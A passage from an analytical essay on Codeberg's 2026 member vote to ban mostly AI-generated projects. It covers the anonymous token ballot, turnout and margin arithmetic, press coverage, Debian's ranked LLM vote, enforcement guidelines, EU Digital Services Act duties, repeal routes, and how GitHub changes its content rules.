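Even with more time, Codeberg's members would have had only one text to accept or reject. KDE's rules allow several texts, which members rank by preference, and the counting method is partly copied from Debian's constitution. Debian's own vote on LLMs in August 2026 had at least five choices. One proposal was to forbid LLM contributions, but according to F-Droid's *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI*, a contributor to the Android app catalogue soon recommended "Choice 5: Responsible Use of Generative AI" as "this new Debian Policy".

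Codeberg's members differ from Debian's, and they might well have chosen the ban from a longer list of options. But there were serious alternatives. Ronacher thought that a host that wants no LLM involvement should say so directly, and that one that objects to spam and wasted resources should write rules about those. Because the ballot had only one text, nobody can tell how many of the 358 would have preferred a limit on storage and computing time, or how many of the 144 would have accepted one.

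## How the ballots were cast and what the count shows

Codeberg's members voted on the AI rule through a web page, using a code sent by email. The software behind the page kept totals but no individual ballots, so nobody can look up how a member voted or recount the result.

### From the email to the counter

A member later quoted the ballot email on an online forum. Its subject was "New poll on polls.codeberg.org", and the poll's title was "Disallow vibe-coded projects (Terms of Use amendment)". The question was whether the member agreed to the changes in pull request 1253. The email contained links to those changes and to the voting page, along with a token, a random code that serves as a ballot paper. The member remembers that the voting page quoted the proposed clause and let voters agree, disagree or abstain.

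Codeberg wrote the voting software and released it under a free licence. The main idea, according to the documentation, is "maximum privacy and anonymity". When somebody creates a poll, the software generates 40-character tokens, saves them in a database and emails them to the participants. Voters paste their token into a form and choose an answer. The software marks the token as used and adds one to the counter for that answer. It doesn't log which answer came with which token, and Codeberg says it doesn't know which member received which token.

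Each token works for only one poll, and several polls can run at once. Members therefore presumably received separate emails and tokens for the AI clause, the promise not to train AI on users' code, and the cryptocurrency clause, and could vote on one and ignore the others.

Codeberg announced the figures for the AI clause but not for the promise, which Posch said "easily passed". With the second count, readers could estimate how many members shared Codeberg's general objection to LLMs but thought a ban on projects went too far.

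### Secrecy and trust

Secrecy matters in a vote like this because people who disagree strongly have to keep working together. Hertzog (*Debian’s General Resolution on AI and LLM*, 2026) welcomed the secret ballot in the Debian developers' August vote on LLMs because people would not have to be scared.

Codeberg's method protects voters well against outsiders. Someone who stole the database after the vote would find a list of tokens, some marked as used, and three totals. These would not reveal how anyone voted, or even who voted.

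It protects them less well against Codeberg's own administrators. In February 2020 a developer changed the software to "keep tokens in database and mark as used with timestamp". If the software still recorded the time in 2026, an administrator watching the database could have seen a token become used at the same moment as the "disagree" counter went up. A copy of the outgoing emails would then have shown whose token it was. According to the ballot email, Codeberg logs neither the email nor the token, which would prevent this. There is no reason to doubt that, but members cannot check it, so their anonymity depends on the administrators' good conduct. Administrators could also read the running totals during the two weeks of voting, which would help anyone campaigning for either side.

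Anyone who has a token can vote with it. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many free software projects, once used emailed tokens too, but later changed its system to look tokens up in its directory of accounts, which prevents people from intercepting a token in an email and voting with it. If someone else used a Codeberg member's token, the member would find out only when they tried to vote. They could complain, but nobody could remove the false vote from the total, because nobody would know which answer it had gone to.

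Nobody can recount the votes either, because the ballots were not stored. An auditor with access to the database could check that the three counters add up to the number of used tokens, and that Codeberg had not created more tokens than it had voters. These checks would catch votes added without a token, but not a faulty or dishonest program that counted some "disagree" answers as "agree".

Muller, in a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, uses "verifiability" to mean the ability to check that the count includes every valid vote and that nobody has manipulated it. A voting system has to provide verifiability and also protect privacy. Doing both is hard online, and Codeberg has mostly chosen privacy.

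Other organisers have tried to offer both. According to openPetition's *Democratic online elections & voting*, nearly 13,000 people voted in a nationwide online referendum the petition site ran in Germany in 2025. openPetition stored the encrypted votes publicly on a blockchain, and voters could use a free program to find and decrypt their own. Codeberg would probably not use a blockchain, since it barred cryptocurrency projects in the same round of voting, but it could publish an ordinary list. The voting page would give each voter a random receipt number, and Codeberg would later publish every number beside that voter's answers. Members could then check their own vote, and anyone could add up the results.

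However, a receipt also lets people prove to others how they voted, so somebody could buy votes or pressure voters. That danger seems small for a vote on hosting rules, and the current system does not fully prevent it, because a member can give the token away. The lack of a recount probably made no difference for the AI rule, as the margin was 214 votes. If a vote ended 252 to 250, the losing side would reasonably ask for a recount, and Codeberg could not provide one.

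### How large the majority was

Members cast 516 ballots. The 358 votes in favour can look like a landslide or a tiny minority, depending on the group they are compared with:

| Group | Size | Share that voted for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Members who voted yes or no | 502 | 71.3% |
| All members who cast a ballot | 516 | 69.4% |
| Active members, if turnout was exactly 50% | 1,032 | 34.7% |
| All paying members, from the budget post | 1,691 | 21.2% |
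| Accounts in late 2025 | over 200,000 | under 0.18% |

Only the first two rows determine whether the motion passed. The ban received 358 of the 516 ballots, 14 more than it would have needed under the two-thirds majority that Codeberg requires for bylaw changes.

The size of the electorate has to be estimated, because Codeberg gave turnout only as "around 50%". That implies about 1,030 active members, up from 786 in late 2025, when they made up 65 per cent of Codeberg's membership. If the same share applied to the 1,691 paying members in Codeberg's budget post, the electorate was about 1,100 and turnout was 47 per cent. On either estimate, about a third of eligible voters chose the ban.

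Codeberg could have given the exact figure, since its database has a token for every eligible voter. In early 2020, it reported 25 votes for a new cash auditor, two against and 14 members who did not vote.

Turnout in that poll was 66 per cent. It was higher still in 2019, when 32 of the 38 active members voted on a tax-related bylaw change that Codeberg reported. Turnout has fallen as the association has grown, which is normal because a few dozen founders and early members care more about administrative matters than a thousand people who joined later.

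Codeberg called the 2026 turnout high, and it was high compared with turnout in Debian's leadership elections. Turnout in Debian's latest election was 33 per cent, and no election since 2019 had exceeded 45 per cent, according to a table posted by the project's secretary (Roeckx, 2026).

The ban would have passed even with fairly large changes in the voting. If 107 of its 358 supporters, or three in ten, had voted against it, the count would have been tied at 251 to 251, and a tie would have rejected it. About as many members stayed away as voted. If they had all voted, they could have defeated the ban only by opposing it by roughly 71 per cent to 29, about the same margin by which the actual voters supported it.

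People who joined shortly before the vote probably didn't decide it either. The electorate had grown by about 250 since late 2025. If half of the newcomers voted, the same turnout as among other members, and all of them supported the ban, the older members would still have approved it by about 233 votes to 144. Some older members must have left, so the number of newcomers was somewhat higher than 250, but they would have had to cast 214 votes, all in favour, to account for the whole margin.

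The 14 abstentions did not affect the outcome. They made up less than 3 per cent of the ballots, so very few members voted without having an opinion. Undecided members may have ignored the email.

The 516 ballots equal about 0.26 per cent of 200,000 accounts. Even allowing for idle accounts, the voters were a small minority of Codeberg's users.

### How accurate the OSnews report was

Holwerda's report on the technology site OSnews gives the three totals correctly. The description around them is less reliable.

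According to the headline, Codeberg's users voted "overwhelmingly" for the ban. That is a fair description of the ballots, with five votes in favour for every two against. Few contested votes in large associations end with a wider gap. But the word makes it easy to forget the 144 people who opposed the motion.

Holwerda also writes that "over 70% of Codeberg members" voted for the ban, which is wrong because the figure covers only members who voted yes or no. About 35 per cent of active members and about 21 per cent of all paying members voted for the ban. Their votes made up just under 70 per cent of the ballots cast, counting the 14 abstentions. Open Source For You's *Codeberg Bans AI-Generated Repositories To Protect Open-Source Commons* (2026) reports a "71% majority vote", which is correct without abstentions. But it places the vote at the assembly on 23 July, a day after the ballot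 closed, and describes the banned code as lacking human oversight, a condition that the clause does not contain.

"User base" is the least accurate phrase. A commenter in the discussion of the cryptocurrency clause that traeai reproduced made the same mistake as the press, believing that anyone could have taken part in the poll. "Programmer" is also a guess, because nobody has to write code to become an active member, though it is probably right for most voters.

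Holwerda's description of the motion as a "complete ban" is accurate if "slopcoded" means mostly AI-generated, since the clause bans all such software. But Holwerda never uses the word "mostly", so readers could easily conclude that Codeberg had banned AI-written code altogether. OMG! Ubuntu's *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (2026) has a similarly broad headline but explains in the text that this is not a blanket ban.

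Holwerda treats the vote as evidence that programmers dislike AI, just like writers and painters, and compares it with opinion polls in which 70 to 80 per cent of people are against AI. The count can't support this, because people who pay dues to a nonprofit alternative to GitHub are not a random sample of programmers, and the motion was narrower than the question of whether AI is good or bad. Alfman, a reader who approves of many uses of AI, commented under the article that the policy was fine. A member with the same views could have been one of the 358 who voted for the ban.

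### Debian's ranked ballot

Debian's vote on LLMs suggests that a yes-or-no question can hide much of what voters think. The discussion period for that vote began on 23 July, the day after Codeberg's vote ended. Matthias Geiger, who proposed banning LLM contributions, listed Codeberg's AI policy among the sources for the proposal's ideas and wording, and linked to the comment announcing Codeberg's result.

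Other developers responded with their own texts, and when voting opened on 15 August there were eight, plus "None of the above". Voters ranked the options by preference. The count compares every pair of options by how many ballots rank one above the other, and an option that wins all of its pairings wins the vote. This is called the Condorcet method, and Debian has additional rules for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

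The table summarises the eight texts and gives two of the comparisons Debian published for each. The first number in each comparison is the votes for that row's option.

| Option | What it would have done | Against "None of the above" | Against option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban via Social Contract | Forbid direct contributions made with any LLM help | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | Allow AI help, with disclosure when it is significant | 267–139 | 148–203 |
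| 3. Reject as far as practical | Ask people to avoid LLMs, forbid LLM-written messages, require disclosure | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| 4. Accept for Debian work | Allow AI help if submitters understand and mark the work | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| 5. Responsible use | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI; encourage disclosure | 281–126 | – |
| 6. Cautious approach | Encourage people to avoid AI, without a ban | 276–133 | 130–210 |
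| 7. Created by humans | Forbid AI output in direct contributions, allow AI for research and analysis | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| 8. Climate destruction | State a position against LLM use, without enforcing it | 225–176 | 154–244 |

An option first needed a majority over "None of the above", with at least 49 developers preferring it. Debian derives that number from the square root of its 1,045 developers. Option 1 needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed the Social Contract, one of Debian's founding documents, but it didn't get even a simple majority. Option 3 also dropped out. Option 5 then beat each of the others in a direct comparison, so Debian did not need its rules for circular results.

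The results file from Debian (2026) contains 425 votes, a turnout of 41 per cent. Option 2 came closest to the winner, and in practice the two differed mainly in their disclosure rules. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* explains that code reviewers may receive changes from a person or a model, and nobody has to tell them which.

Debian's result for option 7 is the most useful number for judging Codeberg's vote. The option would have forbidden AI output in direct contributions, and it beat "None of the above" by 213 to 192. If Debian had held a yes-or-no vote on this option alone, it might well have passed, and the press would have reported that Debian's developers had voted to ban AI-generated contributions. But the developers preferred option 5, which bans nothing, to option 7 by 251 to 139.

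Six of the eight texts had a majority over "None of the above", even though they contradict each other. Any of the six could plausibly have passed as the only text on the ballot. This is somewhat uncertain, because people may rank "None of the above" differently when they have eight alternatives. But the count suggests that whoever writes the only text in a yes-or-no vote has a lot of influence over the outcome.

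### What a ranked ballot could have revealed at Codeberg

The 358 votes at Codeberg show only that these members preferred the ban to no change. Debian's result does not mean that they wanted something milder, because Debian was deciding how its own contributors may work, while Codeberg was deciding which projects to host at its own expense.

Suppose the ballot had also offered a rule on resources, as Ronacher suggested, that limited every project's storage and computing time. If all 144 opponents of the ban and 108 of its 358 supporters had preferred this limit, it would have beaten the ban by 252 votes to 250. This is plausible because some members were probably most worried about money and servers.

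A stricter rule could also have won if enough supporters saw the ban as a compromise and preferred to exclude LLM-written code completely. Some opponents may have disliked a limit even more than the ban, for instance because they run large hand-written projects with a lot of automatic testing.

A ranked ballot would also have shown what the opponents wanted. Members who think Codeberg should host any free software and members who want a ban with a clearer threshold had to give the same answer in July. It would help Codeberg's leaders to know the size of each group, because they could win over the second with a better text.

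At Debian, several developers publicly supported more than one option. Lucas Nussbaum proposed option 2 and seconded options 5 and 6. Ian Jackson proposed option 3 and seconded options 1 and 8. They evidently had a favourite and some acceptable alternatives, a preference that voters cannot express with "agree" or "disagree".

Ranking takes more work. Hertzog did not find it easy to vote, and grep.be's *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026) also describes difficulty voting. The developer who wrote it had feelings about LLMs that were more complicated than "good" or "bad", and had to form an opinion on a whole list of statements. *Debian General Resolution 2026/002* (2026) compares the options side by side. It was made with the help of an LLM and warns voters that it might contain errors. Eight long texts are probably too many for Codeberg, where many members are not used to such votes, but three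 or four short ones would be manageable.

Codeberg could let members rank the options and still keep their ballots secret. Its software cannot count rankings today, but the Condorcet method requires only the totals for each pair of options. Four options make six pairs, so twelve counters, two for each pair, would be enough. The software could add each ballot to these counters and then discard it, as it does now with three counters.

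Even more simply, Codeberg could have used its existing software to send members a second poll alongside the first, asking whether they preferred the ban or a limit on resources for all projects. The result could have been advisory, and the assembly could have used it the following year if the ban worked badly.

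## How the result was turned into an enforced rule

Codeberg added the clause to its Terms of Use within two days after voting ended. The clause doesn't specify who decides whether a project breaks it, or what happens to a project that does.

The announcement of 23 July answered part of this. It said that users would not see a mass deletion "within days" and that moderators would not begin by listing every affected repository. Instead, they would work out the rule as they handled actual cases, starting from some examples in the announcement, which it called "early, but informal guidelines".

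Members had therefore finished voting before they could read how Codeberg meant to apply the rule. Under Codeberg's bylaws, the Presidium carries out the assembly's decisions and may delegate tasks to teams, so it is normal for moderators to settle details. But nobody asked the assembly to approve the guidelines, and Codeberg can rewrite them without a vote.

### The informal guidelines

Codeberg sorts its examples into three groups:

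| Likely treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unlikely to be affected | Projects with an active community that maintains the software; projects with a significant history from before LLMs; projects that accepted some LLM-generated contributions from others but otherwise don't use LLMs heavily |
| Discouraged but probably tolerated | Side projects and experiments that use few resources; specialised tools and scripts that would hardly find a community anyway |
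| Possibly no longer welcome | Projects that LLM agents create autonomously; projects written and maintained with heavy LLM use; projects using far more storage or CI/CD than the people involved could have needed for handmade work; projects closely tied to LLMs, such as LLM-written tools for using LLMs; users who send LLM contributions to projects that forbid them |

Developers in the last group don't have to move right away, though Codeberg suggests that another host might suit them better.

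The clause's only test is whether generative AI wrote most of the code. Under the guidelines, a project's age, community, purpose and use of resources also matter. The guidelines' last example concerns a contributor's behaviour, which is sending generated patches to a project that forbids them. The clause doesn't cover this, because the contributor may not own a repository.

Three invented projects show how much the two texts differ. The first is a library for reading map files, which a developer wrote by hand in 2014. An LLM has done nearly all the maintenance since 2025 and has written or rewritten 25,000 of the 40,000 lines. If moderators count the lines in the current version, the clause forbids the library. The guidelines probably allow it because of its long history. But it also comes close to the third group because an LLM now maintains it, and the guidelines don't specify which consideration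 takes priority. The developer's case for keeping the library on Codeberg gets weaker every year as the LLM replaces more of the old code.

The second project is a 150-line script, written entirely by an LLM, that renames holiday photos. It clearly breaches the clause, but Codeberg would probably tolerate it because storing it costs almost nothing. That tolerance is sensible but hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, in which Codeberg says it won't use its limited resources to store single-use software.

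The third is a backup program that a group of AI agents built in a month on one person's instructions. Every change triggers tests for twelve platforms, and the system publishes a 300-megabyte release every night. The program violates the clause and fits at least three of the examples in the last group.

Codeberg could have dealt with the backup program without the new clause. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, in a version from before the vote, tell users to ask first if they want more than 750 MiB of Git storage, more than 1.5 GiB for packages, large files and attachments, or a lot of CI/CD. The backup program would pass the 1.5 GiB limit in less than a week. In the same document, Codeberg reserves the right to refuse service to anyone whose use of resources it considers unreasonable.

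The Terms of Use already gave moderators even wider powers. In *Per the service's terms, you may not express negative opinions about them*, Dr_Jeff (2026) quotes a passage from March that allowed Codeberg to suspend any account used for activities harming the association "directly or indirectly", even if the Terms didn't list those activities. The title overstates what the Terms prohibited, but a moderator could have relied on the passage to remove the backup program in the spring.

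The clause mostly gives moderators a simpler reason to refuse large generated projects. Its biggest legal effect is on small and old projects, which Codeberg says it will mostly leave alone.

The guidelines would have made a better rule than the clause, because they are much closer to the burdens Codeberg complains about. The owner of the map library now depends on the goodwill of the site's moderators, which is one reason Ronacher thinks the policy leaves too much to them. The order of events may also have affected the vote, since a member with a library like this one had good reason to vote against the clause in July but might have accepted the guidelines.

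### Finding the projects

Codeberg doesn't plan to spend much time or money scanning repositories automatically, and It's FOSS expected Codeberg to enforce the rule case by case. Moderators will therefore depend largely on user reports and on what they notice themselves.

People on a forum for the Zig programming language expected the same. In the thread *Codeberg new LLM policy*, one predicted that Codeberg would act only against major offenders, after manual reports. A member of the association who was not very active thought that such a small team could never catch every project but still valued the rule as a signal. Another commenter saw it mainly as something moderators could point to when a project was causing trouble. Several expected the rule to work mostly by deterring people, although one doubted that it would change much, because people who dislike AI were already more likely to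 choose Codeberg.

Moderators also have to deal with spam. One commenter in that thread guessed that 50 to 75 per cent of the accounts created each day are for casinos, advertising or other spam. If that is even roughly right, a generated photo script is a low priority.

Defnull, whose reading of the cryptocurrency clause the Presidium endorsed, considered the lack of time a safeguard. In the discussion that traeai copied, defnull argued that there would be no purge because banning a project takes far more work than leaving it alone. Nobody has a right to have an AI project removed, so moderators can dismiss malicious reports without disproving them.

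That is a fair answer to the fear of mass bans, but it doesn't address uneven enforcement. Well-known projects and unpopular developers will attract more reports than obscure ones, whatever their code is like. Some coding tools add a line to each change naming the AI that wrote it, so developers who leave these lines in are easy to catch, while those who delete them may never be caught. Moderators could reduce this unfairness by starting with the projects that use the most storage and computing time.

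### How users found out

Codeberg told users about the change with a banner at the top of its website, followed by the announcement. Users who only send code from the command line could miss the banner for months because they don't visit the website.

This was reason enough for マリウス, who saw the banner on the day the result was settled, to leave Codeberg after a few months. マリウス had no project in either banned category, but did not want to depend on a host that could change its terms without telling users it was considering a change, and planned to look into running a separate public Git server. The blogger also called the bans close to censorship and argued that each one sets a precedent for banning another category, whose developers may have applauded the first ban.

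Readers on an online forum disagreed with much of this. Some pointed out that Codeberg had always restricted what people could host and had never promised space for every kind of software. One donated to Codeberg partly for that reason. Another compared it to a server shared by school friends, who owe nobody else an account. A third welcomed the plan for a separate server because they didn't want everyone's projects to end up on a single site.

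The replies about Codeberg's mission answer the charge of censorship well, particularly since anyone can move a project to another Forgejo site. The comparison with school friends is weaker, because Codeberg invites the public to move there and asks for donations. Neither reply addresses the complaint about notice, and at least one reader agreed it was troubling that ordinary users learned of the decision so late. The worry about precedents is also partly justified, since the members banned two categories in a single round of voting. But a third ban would need another majority, so the leadership can't add categories on its own.

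After the result, users asked questions in the comments under the pull requests. On the cryptocurrency pull request, a non-member suggested locking the thread because a popular technology site had linked to it. Another commenter took this as an attempt by "elites" to end the debate. The Presidium later locked the thread, and anyone with questions about the AI rule had to use a chat room.

Moving an angry discussion to a chat room makes it easier to moderate, but the answers are hard to find afterwards. If the owner of the map library asks there whether the library may stay, the next person with an old library will probably have to ask again. Codeberg could have closed the threads and still collected the common questions on a public page. It already has a public repository where users ask for extra storage or computing time, and it could handle doubtful AI projects the same way. Other developers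 could then look up its earlier decisions.

### August to December 2026

Hardly anything is publicly known about how Codeberg enforced the rule in its first months. By early December, no removals under the AI clause, appeals or changes to its wording seem to have made the news. That is weak evidence that there were none, because a developer who quietly moves to another host after a moderator's message leaves little trace.

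Some departures did become public. *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (K, 2026) reported on 22 August that the web browser Helium had removed its mirrors from Codeberg. A mirror is a copy of a repository whose main version is somewhere else, so Helium could leave with very little disruption. A developer in the cryptocurrency thread also promised to leave. None of their projects was about cryptocurrencies, but one was a toolkit for a data format that a cryptocurrency happens to use, and the developer didn't trust moderators to see the difference.

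Other projects still moved to Codeberg. One person set up a shared space there for projects in the programming language Haskell, as an alternative to the one on GitHub. They wanted to leave GitHub, which they considered increasingly unstable, but warned that Codeberg's policies on LLMs and cryptocurrency made it unsuitable for some Haskell projects. According to the thread *Haskell on Codeberg*, both GHCup, a program for installing Haskell's tools, and its graphical version moved to the new space.

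These cases are too few to show whether more projects left Codeberg because of the ban than joined because of it. Monthly figures for new and deleted repositories would help, though other events, such as the outage in November, would also affect them.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to most online services since February 2024. It regulates how hosts announce and enforce their terms, with lighter duties for organisations that have fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Codeberg has two part-time employees, far below the staff limit.

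| Duty under the DSA | Does it apply to a small host? |
|---|---|
| Tell users about significant changes to the terms (Article 14) | Yes |
| Explain moderation clearly in the terms and enforce them objectively and proportionately (Article 14) | Yes |
| Give the affected user reasons for a removal or suspension (Article 17) | Yes |
| Publish a yearly report on moderation (Article 15) | No |
| Run an internal complaints system (Article 20) | No |
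| Send the reasons for each removal to a public EU database (Article 24) | No |

The act covers services normally provided for payment, so a host funded by donations could argue that the act doesn't apply to it. Relying on that argument would be risky for Codeberg. Mastodon GmbH, the German company behind the Mastodon social network, also depends on donations for its free software and servers. Kollmann's *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers* mentions several exchanges with Germany's Federal Network Agency about complying with the DSA in the first half of 2026.

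If the act applies, the banner and the announcement were probably enough notice. Article 14 requires a host to inform users of a significant change, but it doesn't require an email, a minimum notice period or consultation with users on a draft. マリウス's complaint was reasonable but probably had no legal basis.

Codeberg's position is weaker on clarity. The host has to explain its restrictions in the Terms, in clear and unambiguous language. A developer who reads only the AI clause will see that the photo script is forbidden, and has to find a blog post to learn that Codeberg will probably tolerate it. Adding the guidelines to the Terms would solve this, but only the assembly can approve the change.

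When moderators remove a project, Article 17 requires them to tell the developer which facts they relied on, which part of the Terms the project breaks and why, whether they used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. For the backup program, a moderator could cite its development history and explain why most of the code appears to come from agents. Writing such an explanation takes some work, which is another reason to expect few removals. Hosts don't owe one to people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk, so the act doesn't slow the removal of most casino spam.

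A friendly suggestion to move elsewhere is not a removal, so it doesn't require a formal statement of reasons. If Codeberg handles most cases through suggestions, it will avoid most of the paperwork, but developers may feel they have no real choice. Because small hosts don't have to run a complaints system or report their removals, outsiders may never learn how often Codeberg removes projects or suggests that they move. One commenter who was delighted with both bans still wanted more transparency in moderation. Codeberg could voluntarily publish a yearly count.

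Mastodon handled its own change of terms more openly. People complained that the first version, from July 2025, sounded corporate and didn't make clear which servers it covered. The company rewrote the terms and published a draft that October. All users could comment on it, though they didn't get a vote. Mastodon announced the finished terms before they took effect on 31 August 2026. It planned to add information on moderation and appeals in December, and promised a preview so that users would have time to read the update.

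### Reversing the rule

Any member, active or supporting, can submit a motion to repeal the AI clause to the next annual assembly, which should meet in the first half of 2027. Other users need to join the association first. Theo planned to join and argue his case from inside, according to *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*.

Opponents can demand an extraordinary assembly before the annual meeting. When the association has more than 1,000 members, the Presidium must call one if at least 100 of them request it in writing, which includes email, and state their reasons. The association has 1,691 members, so 100 is about 6 per cent. The bylaws don't restrict this right to active members, so supporting members probably count towards the 100. The Presidium must also call an assembly on its own initiative if the association's interests require one.

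The 144 members who voted against the ban would be more than enough to demand a new vote, but the secret ballot makes them hard to find. They would have to identify themselves, for instance in the members' forum. If the usual six weeks' notice and a two-week ballot applied, a new vote would end about two months after the demand.

Winning that vote would be much harder than forcing it to be held. If the same people voted again, 108 of the ban's 358 supporters would have to switch sides. If nobody switched, opponents would need 215 new voters on their side. At the normal minimum dues, those new members would pay €5,160 a year in total. The Executive Board could also reject their applications.

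An amendment would have a better chance than a full repeal. Opponents could propose writing the guidelines into the Terms, protecting small scripts and projects with a long history, and setting a fixed resource limit for the rest. Supporters who mainly worry about servers would lose little by agreeing.

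## How GitHub changes its content rules

GitHub's staff decide its content rules. The company, which Microsoft owns, posts drafts publicly and reads the comments, but users cannot vote on the rules or force a repeal. GitHub has not adopted anything like Codeberg's ban, and it sells AI coding tools.

### The documents and the people behind them

Everyone with a GitHub account accepts the Terms of Service, which include the Acceptable Use Policies. These policies forbid harassment, malware campaigns and spam, among other things. The current Terms took effect on 27 April 2026. ConductAtlas' *GitHub Terms of Service*, part of an automated archive of companies' terms, still listed them as the latest version on 21 October.

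GitHub reserves the right in its Terms to amend them at any time at its "sole discretion". It promises at least 30 days' notice of material changes, on the website or by email, and treats anyone who keeps using the site afterwards as having agreed. Other changes need no advance notice. The Terms give only one example of a material change, a price increase, so GitHub has a lot of room to decide what else counts as material.

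GitHub's documents name no committee or officer with the final say. Vollmer (2021), in *GitHub's developer-first approach to content moderation*, wrote that the job of director of platform policy and counsel included building the company's approach to moderation. A later pull request by jessephus (2025), a GitHub employee, shows the last steps of one change. A colleague approved the text with a thumbs-up, and jessephus merged it within eight minutes of asking for approval. GitHub presumably made the decision internally before then.

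GitHub keeps its policies in a public repository called site-policy, where anyone can open an issue or suggest an edit. GitHub says someone from its legal department will see the feedback, but doesn't promise a reply. A draft usually stays open for only 24 hours before it takes effect, but GitHub posts material changes to the Terms, the Acceptable Use Policies or the privacy statement 30 days ahead.

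GitHub used to allow 30 days for comments on most documents. It shortened the period because it found that comments tended to arrive soon after a draft appeared, and the wait was delaying releases. A day is enough for correcting typing errors, but a user who doesn't watch the repository is unlikely to notice a draft within 24 hours. GitHub alone decides which changes are important enough for the longer period.

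### Drafts that changed after comments

GitHub does not have to follow comments on its rules. Its *Site policy* includes a template that explains how users can have their edits "considered", and staff don't have to justify a refusal. Still, users have changed some of the rules.

In 2017, users responded to new Terms of Service with 45 issues and 17 pull requests, by GitHub's count. GitHub (2017) then clarified a new section on private repositories, updated an amendment for the US federal government and corrected typos. It postponed other ideas that it liked. The changes were mostly improvements to the wording of a contract GitHub had already decided to introduce.

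The 2021 rules on malware are a better example. GitHub opened a month-long discussion about security research, where code that helps defenders study an attack can also help criminals carry one out. Researchers commented on the pull request, and some spoke with GitHub directly. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) credits this feedback for several "key changes" to the draft, including an explicit permission for such research. It probably helped that security researchers are well connected and that GitHub wanted to keep their work on the site.

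### From draft to rule: the ban on deepfake tools

On 18 April 2024, GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* proposed barring projects that encourage, or "suggest in any way", the use of synthetic media to make disinformation or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub cited that year's elections, several well-known deepfake cases and the laws politicians were proposing in response. It wanted to treat these tools like malware, removing harmful projects while allowing research.

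The comment period ran until 20 May, and the rule took effect two days later. By then, the pull request by jessephus (2024) had received ten comments from eight users and five replies from two GitHub employees.

Several users found the draft vague. One asked whether it would ban Stable Diffusion, a general image generator that people also use for deepfakes. An employee answered that the rule did not cover general-purpose tools, only those that were made specifically for the forbidden uses or encouraged them. Another user asked about AI models without built-in restrictions and was told that research projects could stay. A third made seven suggestions, including labels for synthetic media and regular internal audits, and received an answer to one of them.

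A user called ZzZombo asked why GitHub was acting against AI tools when it had refused to remove cheating software for video games. After almost four weeks without an answer, ZzZombo asked again. GitHub replied, "We are not making any further policy changes at this time." The announced 30 days were ending by then, and GitHub did not mention a change to the draft in any of its replies.

The developer of DeepFaceLab, a face-swapping program, had the most to lose but joined the discussion too late, writing on 21 May that GitHub was going to remove the repository in three days. An employee replied that GitHub wanted to keep such research public, offered more time and asked the developer to remove links to sites that distribute non-consensual images. The developer objected that the links led only to a forum on such a site, and that people who build deepfake detectors need these programs to produce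 training data. Nobody from GitHub answers the second point in detail in the public thread, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*.

Half of the ten comments came within three days of the draft, which fits GitHub's reason for shortening most comment periods. But DeepFaceLab's developer commented 33 days after the draft appeared, apparently because GitHub had just contacted them about the repository. People affected by a rule can easily miss the consultation if they first hear about the rule when the company starts to enforce it.

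When GitHub revised the rule the following year, it announced a 30-day comment period for four separate policies, including one on synthetic media and AI tools. Hardly anyone responded this time, and the only comment that seems to have come from outside the company was "Double check". Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, reviewed all eight changed files and generated no comments.

GitHub's current policy explicitly names large language models and forbids projects that promote their use for child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or non-consensual sexual images. It no longer mentions disinformation, although GitHub's general rules still forbid some deceptive content. The 2025 announcement described a reorganisation and some additions but did not mention that removal. The policy also lists what moderators look at, including how a project advertises itself and which sites it links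 to. The one-sentence rule GitHub announced in 2024 had no such list. GitHub may have added one as a late response to complaints about vagueness, or it may equally have learned from enforcing the rule that one was needed.

| Change | Public response | What happened to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of Service, 2017 | 45 issues and 17 pull requests | Clarifications and corrections |
| Malware and security research, 2021 | A month of public comments, plus direct talks | Substantial changes, credited to feedback |
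| Deepfake tools, 2024 | 10 comments from 8 users before it took effect | No announced change |
| AI tools and three other policies, 2025 | Apparently one two-word comment | No announced change |

### Training AI on what users type into Copilot

On 25 March 2026, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) gave Copilot users 30 days' notice that GitHub would train AI models on data from their use of the tool, starting on 24 April.

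The change applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, the data includes prompts, Copilot's answers, code snippets, file names and repository structure. GitHub can share it with Microsoft but not with outside AI providers. GitHub's product chief argued that data from real use improves the models, and said programmers had accepted more suggestions after a test with data from Microsoft employees.

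Users could opt out in their settings, and earlier opt-outs remained valid. But users could not change the default, so people who missed the notice take part. Customers on business and enterprise plans are exempt because separate agreements govern their data.

The opt-out also leaves some code available for training. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories merely because it stores them, but it may use code that Copilot handles while somebody works in one. If two friends share a private repository through personal accounts and only one opts out, the other's Copilot sessions can apparently still send both friends' code to GitHub. GitHub also claims a separate licence to train AI on code in public repositories, and the opt-out doesn't apply to that licence.

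The accompanying rewrite of the Terms added or changed about a quarter of the text. ConductAtlas (2026) counted 36 new sentences and 58 modified ones in a document of 368. Some of the new wording favours users. GitHub used to claim the right to remove content that broke the rules "in our sole discretion", and ConductAtlas's comparison shows that it has dropped those words from the clause. But under its Acceptable Use Policies, GitHub still has "full discretion" over how it responds to a violation, so the practical difference is probably small.

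Developers who disliked the change could opt out, stop using Copilot or leave GitHub. These options were useful, especially to someone who could move to another host in an afternoon. But each helped only the person who took it, and the default was still in the Terms six months later.

### Letting projects turn contributors away

Users had more influence over a different AI problem. Maintainers, the people who look after a project and review changes to it, were receiving more LLM-written pull requests than they could handle. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two remedies on 13 February. A project can turn off pull requests entirely, which also hides existing ones, or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change its files.

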